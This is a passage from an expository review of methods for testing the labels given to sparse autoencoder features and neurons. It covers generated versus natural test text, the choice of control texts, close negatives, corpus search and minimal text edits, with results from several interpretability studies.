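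Language can cause a similar false pass. If a feature fires only on English greetings but is labeled "greetings", a generator that writes only in English will never expose the error. Puri and colleagues warn that language models may treat a concept expressed in English as the concept itself, but mention the language when it is not English.

### Features that don't fire on shortened text

The clearest evidence for false failures comes from natural text. Many features stopped firing on their activating examples when Tian and colleagues shortened the text, so they included the 90% rule in their filter.

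Since they also excluded rare features, the exclusion rates they report could seem to combine the two causes. Their detailed counts suggest otherwise:

| SAEs | Features evaluated | Left after the 90% rule | Excluded by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller SAEs, average | 1,006 | 648 | 35.6% |
| Gemma Scope, 65K | 2,336 | 1,144 | 51.0% |
| Gemma Scope, 131K | 2,438 | 990 | 59.4% |
| Gemma Scope, 262K | 2,381 | 798 | 66.6% |
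| Gemma Scope, 524K | 2,339 | 629 | 73.2% |
| Gemma Scope, 1M | 2,278 | 485 | 78.8% |

The researchers started with 2,500 features for each Gemma Scope SAE, so they seem to have dropped only 2% to 9% of them for rarity. The percentages in the last column don't include the dropped features.

Two failures in 15 examples are enough to exclude a feature, so the exclusion of 79% of features in the largest SAEs does not mean that those features are inactive on short text. Tian and colleagues think shortening the examples probably caused the failures, but some examples may have activated the feature so weakly that any small change would have stopped it from activating.

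Generated text failed on many of the same features. For the smaller SAEs, average sensitivity was 0.83 before the exclusion and 0.98 after it, which implies about 0.55 for the excluded features. So if short natural text reliably activated a feature, short generated text nearly always did too. This is good evidence that generated text isn't a problem in itself, at least when the model can imitate real examples. For the excluded features, generated text failed almost half the time, and in an ordinary generation test those failures would have counted against the label.

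Short text can't explain most of the failures in ordinary generation tests. Even before the exclusion, 11% to 22% of the texts failed for Gemma SAEs with 65,000 features, depending on the design, which is far below the failure rate of about 70% that FADE's clarity score implies for Neuronpedia's labels.

Longer texts would probably prevent some false failures. Researchers could also put each generated sentence after a natural passage on another subject and count only the activations on that sentence.

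### Making silent features fire

Gur-Arieh and colleagues used constructed text to try to activate features that natural text had not. Neuronpedia lists features as "dead" if they never fire on its sample of text, and in some Gemma 2 SAEs up to 29% of features are dead. The researchers sampled 1,850 dead features from Gemma 2 2B and made about 1,600 prompts for each. Gemini wrote 150 of these prompts as sentences, mainly from labels based on the feature's effect on output. The other 1,450 were random combinations of tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses, placed after the start-of-text marker. The researchers counted a feature as revived if any prompt activated it.

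They revived 491 features in the residual stream (62%) and 85 in the MLP layers (9.1%). These figures imply about 1,730 features in total, slightly fewer than the stated 1,850. Of the 576 revived features, 423 fired on a single token after the start marker, and only 70 fired on one of Gemini's sentences.

The experiment shows that a feature can fire on constructed text even if it never fired on a large sample of natural text, so a pass doesn't prove that the feature plays any role in normal use. But the usual generation test uses sentences rather than isolated tokens. Gemini's sentences revived only about 4% of the features, even with 150 attempts per feature, so a test with five to 20 sentences should rarely produce this kind of false pass.

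The number of attempts also makes the 62% less impressive. If a feature fires on one in 1,000 unrelated prompts, 1,600 such prompts have an 80% chance of activating it at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁶⁰⁰). The researchers don't report a comparison with randomly chosen tokens, so it's hard to tell how much the labels and token lists helped.

The experiment also doesn't show that these features never fire on natural text. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, Neuronpedia uses 25,000 sequences of 128 tokens, or 3.2 million tokens. A feature that fires on one token in 10 million would have a 73% chance of never firing in that sample. The sample covers single tokens after a start marker even less well, because it can contain at most 25,000 different first tokens, while Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000. Many revived features may simply fire when a text starts with a particular token, and none of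 the sampled sequences started with it.

In at least one case, the generated text probably filled a gap in the corpus. Vocabulary projection gave a dead feature the label "gaming, focusing on players, gameplay, and game mechanics". The feature fired on a prompt about player agency and branching narratives, and when the researchers amplified it, the model often wrote about games. This seems unlikely to be a false pass, since natural text about game design would probably activate the feature too.

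### Comparing generated and natural images

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) compared generated and natural inputs directly in *CoSy*, using image classifiers. In their version of the generation test, Stable Diffusion XL generates 50 images from a label, and natural photographs serve as controls. The researchers score the label by AUC and by the difference in mean activation between the two sets, divided by the standard deviation on the control images.

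The comparison used output neurons, each of which stands for a known class such as "coffee mug". It covered 50 classes in four models, with 50 generated and 50 natural images per class. The generated images tended to activate the neurons slightly more, but the difference was small compared with its variation between classes. One possible reason is that image generators produce typical examples, whereas a mug in a photograph may be half hidden behind a laptop. If so, generated images bias the test towards passing wrong explanations.

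They also checked whether the look of generated images was enough to activate a neuron:

| Model | AUC, correct label | AUC, random label |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.99 | 0.49 |

Random labels scored slightly below 0.5. They would have scored above 0.5 if these neurons responded to the generator's style, so style can't explain the high scores of the correct labels.

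However, the scores for random labels had a standard deviation of about 0.22. If the 50 images were independent draws from the control images, it would be about √(1/(12 × 50)), or 0.04. The extra variation probably arises because all 50 images show the same subject, which may or may not activate the neuron strongly. With this much variation, roughly one random label in seven would score above 0.7, so a score of 0.7 is weak evidence for a single label, even with 50 images.

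These checks cover only output neurons for concrete objects, which were trained to respond to exactly those objects. Kopf and colleagues used their test to compare three labelling methods in the hidden layers, where nobody knows the correct labels. Average AUC ranged from 0.44 to 0.65 for MILAN and from 0.73 to 0.96 for CLIP-Dissect and INVERT. INVERT chooses its labels by AUC, which may give it an advantage on this measure.

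Some of MILAN's labels may have scored low even though they were correct. They include "white areas" and "similar patterns", which an image generator can't easily draw, and Kopf and colleagues think this contributed to the low scores. They also argue that explanations should be understandable to people, so a label that is hard to draw may be a bad one. That seems fair for "similar patterns", but "white areas" is clear and could be exactly right for a neuron. Scores also tended to be lower in earlier layers, where neurons respond to simpler patterns, and it's hard to say whether worse labels or worse pictures caused this.

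A similar comparison would be easy for common labels. Many natural sentences mention a day of the week, for example, so researchers could measure the same neuron's hit rate on both natural and generated sentences. If the two rates agreed for a few hundred common labels, that would be good evidence that generated text is a fair test, though it might still be unfair to rare or abstract labels.

### Choosing control texts

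A different choice of control texts can fix some of these problems, but each choice has its own weakness:

| Control texts | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, unrelated to the label | Same style as the fitting texts | May mention the topic they should avoid |
| Natural, chosen at random | No instruction to avoid a topic | Different style, and some may fit the label |
| Generated from other features' labels | Same style, with no topic to avoid | Some may fit the label |
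| Generated near misses | Can expose a label that is too narrow | The generator must know where the label stops |
| Natural, similar to activating text, but silent | Can expose a label that is too broad | A judge must decide which texts fit |

Puri and colleagues chose random natural text because they were worried about contamination. They compare a request for unrelated text to asking a language model not to think about pink elephants. Their approach relies on the labelled concept being rare. If a share s of the control texts also fit the label, even a perfect label loses some of its score. A generated text beats every control text that doesn't fit, and on average half of those that do, so

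P = (1 − s) + s/2

clarity = 2P − 1 = 1 − s

The highest expected clarity is 0.99 for a label that fits 1% of sentences, which is a negligible loss, but only 0.60 for a label such as "sentences in the past tense", which might fit 40%.

Natural controls require little computation per label when researchers test many labels. Running a large corpus through the model takes a lot of computation, but a single pass gives the activations of every feature in the layer, and researchers can reuse them for each label.

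A more serious problem is that generated text can differ in style from the control text. Puri and colleagues use the Pile, which contains many kinds of text, including computer code. If a neuron responds to clean, complete sentences, almost anything a language model writes will activate it more than the average control text does, so any label for that neuron would pass the test.

Text generated from other features' labels would show whether a feature responds to the style of generated text, as the random labels did in the image test. This takes almost no extra work, since for each feature, a study of 1,000 already has text generated from the other 999 labels. PRISM ran this sanity check on GPT-2 XL neurons and found a mean AUC close to 0.5. Style therefore had little effect on average, though it could still matter for individual neurons.

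These controls don't help much with a label that is too broad, such as "belt" for a feature that responds to "under someone's belt". *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* addresses this with "close negatives", which are sentences chosen for their similarity but which don't activate the feature. For the idiom, these should include sentences about leather belts and seat belts.

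Suppose a judge applies the label "belt" to 100 sentences that activate the neuron and 100 that don't. If the non-activating sentences are random, probably none will mention a belt, and accuracy will be 100%. If they are close negatives and half of them mention a belt, accuracy falls to 75%. All the text is natural, so a generator can't have caused the drop.

The paper reports that its close negatives are more effective at proving labels wrong. It also proposes building labels from separate components and refining them by searching a tree of alternatives, and reports that both improve label quality. The main extra work in using close negatives is the similarity search. Researchers could convert each corpus sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning and reuse those lists for every feature. But close negatives replace only the silent texts, and they can't show how a feature responds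 to parts of the label that are rare in the corpus.

### Searching a corpus for text that fits

Researchers can avoid generated text by searching a corpus for text that fits the label. Turner, Jermyn and Batson did this in Anthropic's July 2024 search of 160,000 snippets, described earlier. The failures they found are important evidence on whether generated text is a fair test, because a generator can't have caused them. But the search covered only a few concepts, so we can't use it to estimate how often such failures happen.

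The cost depends on how common the concept is:

| Share of texts that fit | Texts to rate for 20 that fit | Expected to fit among 160,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20,000 | 160 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 million | 1.6 |

Every generation test needs only 20 sentences. Tian and colleagues chose generation partly because it is more efficient than filtering a dataset.

Rare concepts also make the judge's mistakes matter more. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 texts fit a label, and the judge accepts 95 of them but also wrongly accepts 1% of the rest. It will then accept 999 texts that don't fit, so even a perfect label for a perfect feature would get a hit rate of only about 9%. Generated text is unlikely to make a correct label look nearly that bad. Rating the accepted texts again would raise the correct share to about 90% if the second set of mistakes were independent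 of the first, but the same model would probably repeat many of its mistakes.

A keyword search would reduce the number of texts to rate, but it would mainly find texts that name the concept, which is also a problem with generated text. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* instead fitted short token patterns with wildcards to a feature's activating text and searched a corpus for matches. This method doesn't need a language model as judge, but it tests the pattern instead of the label, and many concepts have no such pattern.

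### Editing text that activates the feature

Another option is to make a small change to a natural text that already activates the feature. The original then acts as the control, with almost the same length, style and context. Here is an invented example for the "belt" feature:

| Text | Highest activation |
|---|---|
| With two novels under her belt, she began a third. | 8.2 |
| With two novels behind her, she began a third. | 0 |
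| With two novels in her belt, she began a third. | 0.4 |
| With a knife under her belt, she began to climb. | 7.9 |

The second text has the same meaning as the first but doesn't activate the feature, so the feature doesn't respond to past achievements in general. The third shows that the word "belt" alone is not enough to activate it. The last has no idiomatic meaning but still activates the feature, which suggests that the feature responds to the wording. We therefore learn more from four short forward passes than we would from a hit rate, and the only other work is writing the edits.

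*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) used a similar technique to change a model's output. It took sentences containing a positive word linked to one feature and replaced that word with one that activates the same feature negatively. This reversed the model's sentiment judgment 73.1% of the time. The figure measures the effect on the model's decision, so it isn't a hit rate for a label, but it shows that changing one word can be a strong test.

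Ma and colleagues insert tokens into text to test whether supposed "reasoning" features respond only to particular words. If adding "therefore" to a recipe activates such a feature, the label "logical reasoning" is wrong, or at least incomplete. They also use a language model to look for counterexamples. The conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, concludes that SAE features can capture simple patterns that occur alongside reasoning, at least in the settings it studies. An ordinary generation test could easily miss this, because text written to show reasoning would contain the same patterns.

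Edits have to stay small, which limits what they can test. Replacing "spoon" with "knife" is a good check of the label "kitchen utensils". But no small edit turns a passage about brain scans into one about scar tissue and nerve fibres, the kind of text the neuroscience feature did not fire on in Anthropic's search. Inserting words can also make a text as unnatural as generated text. For example, a feature might fire on a recipe containing a stray "therefore", but such a text might never appear in normal use.
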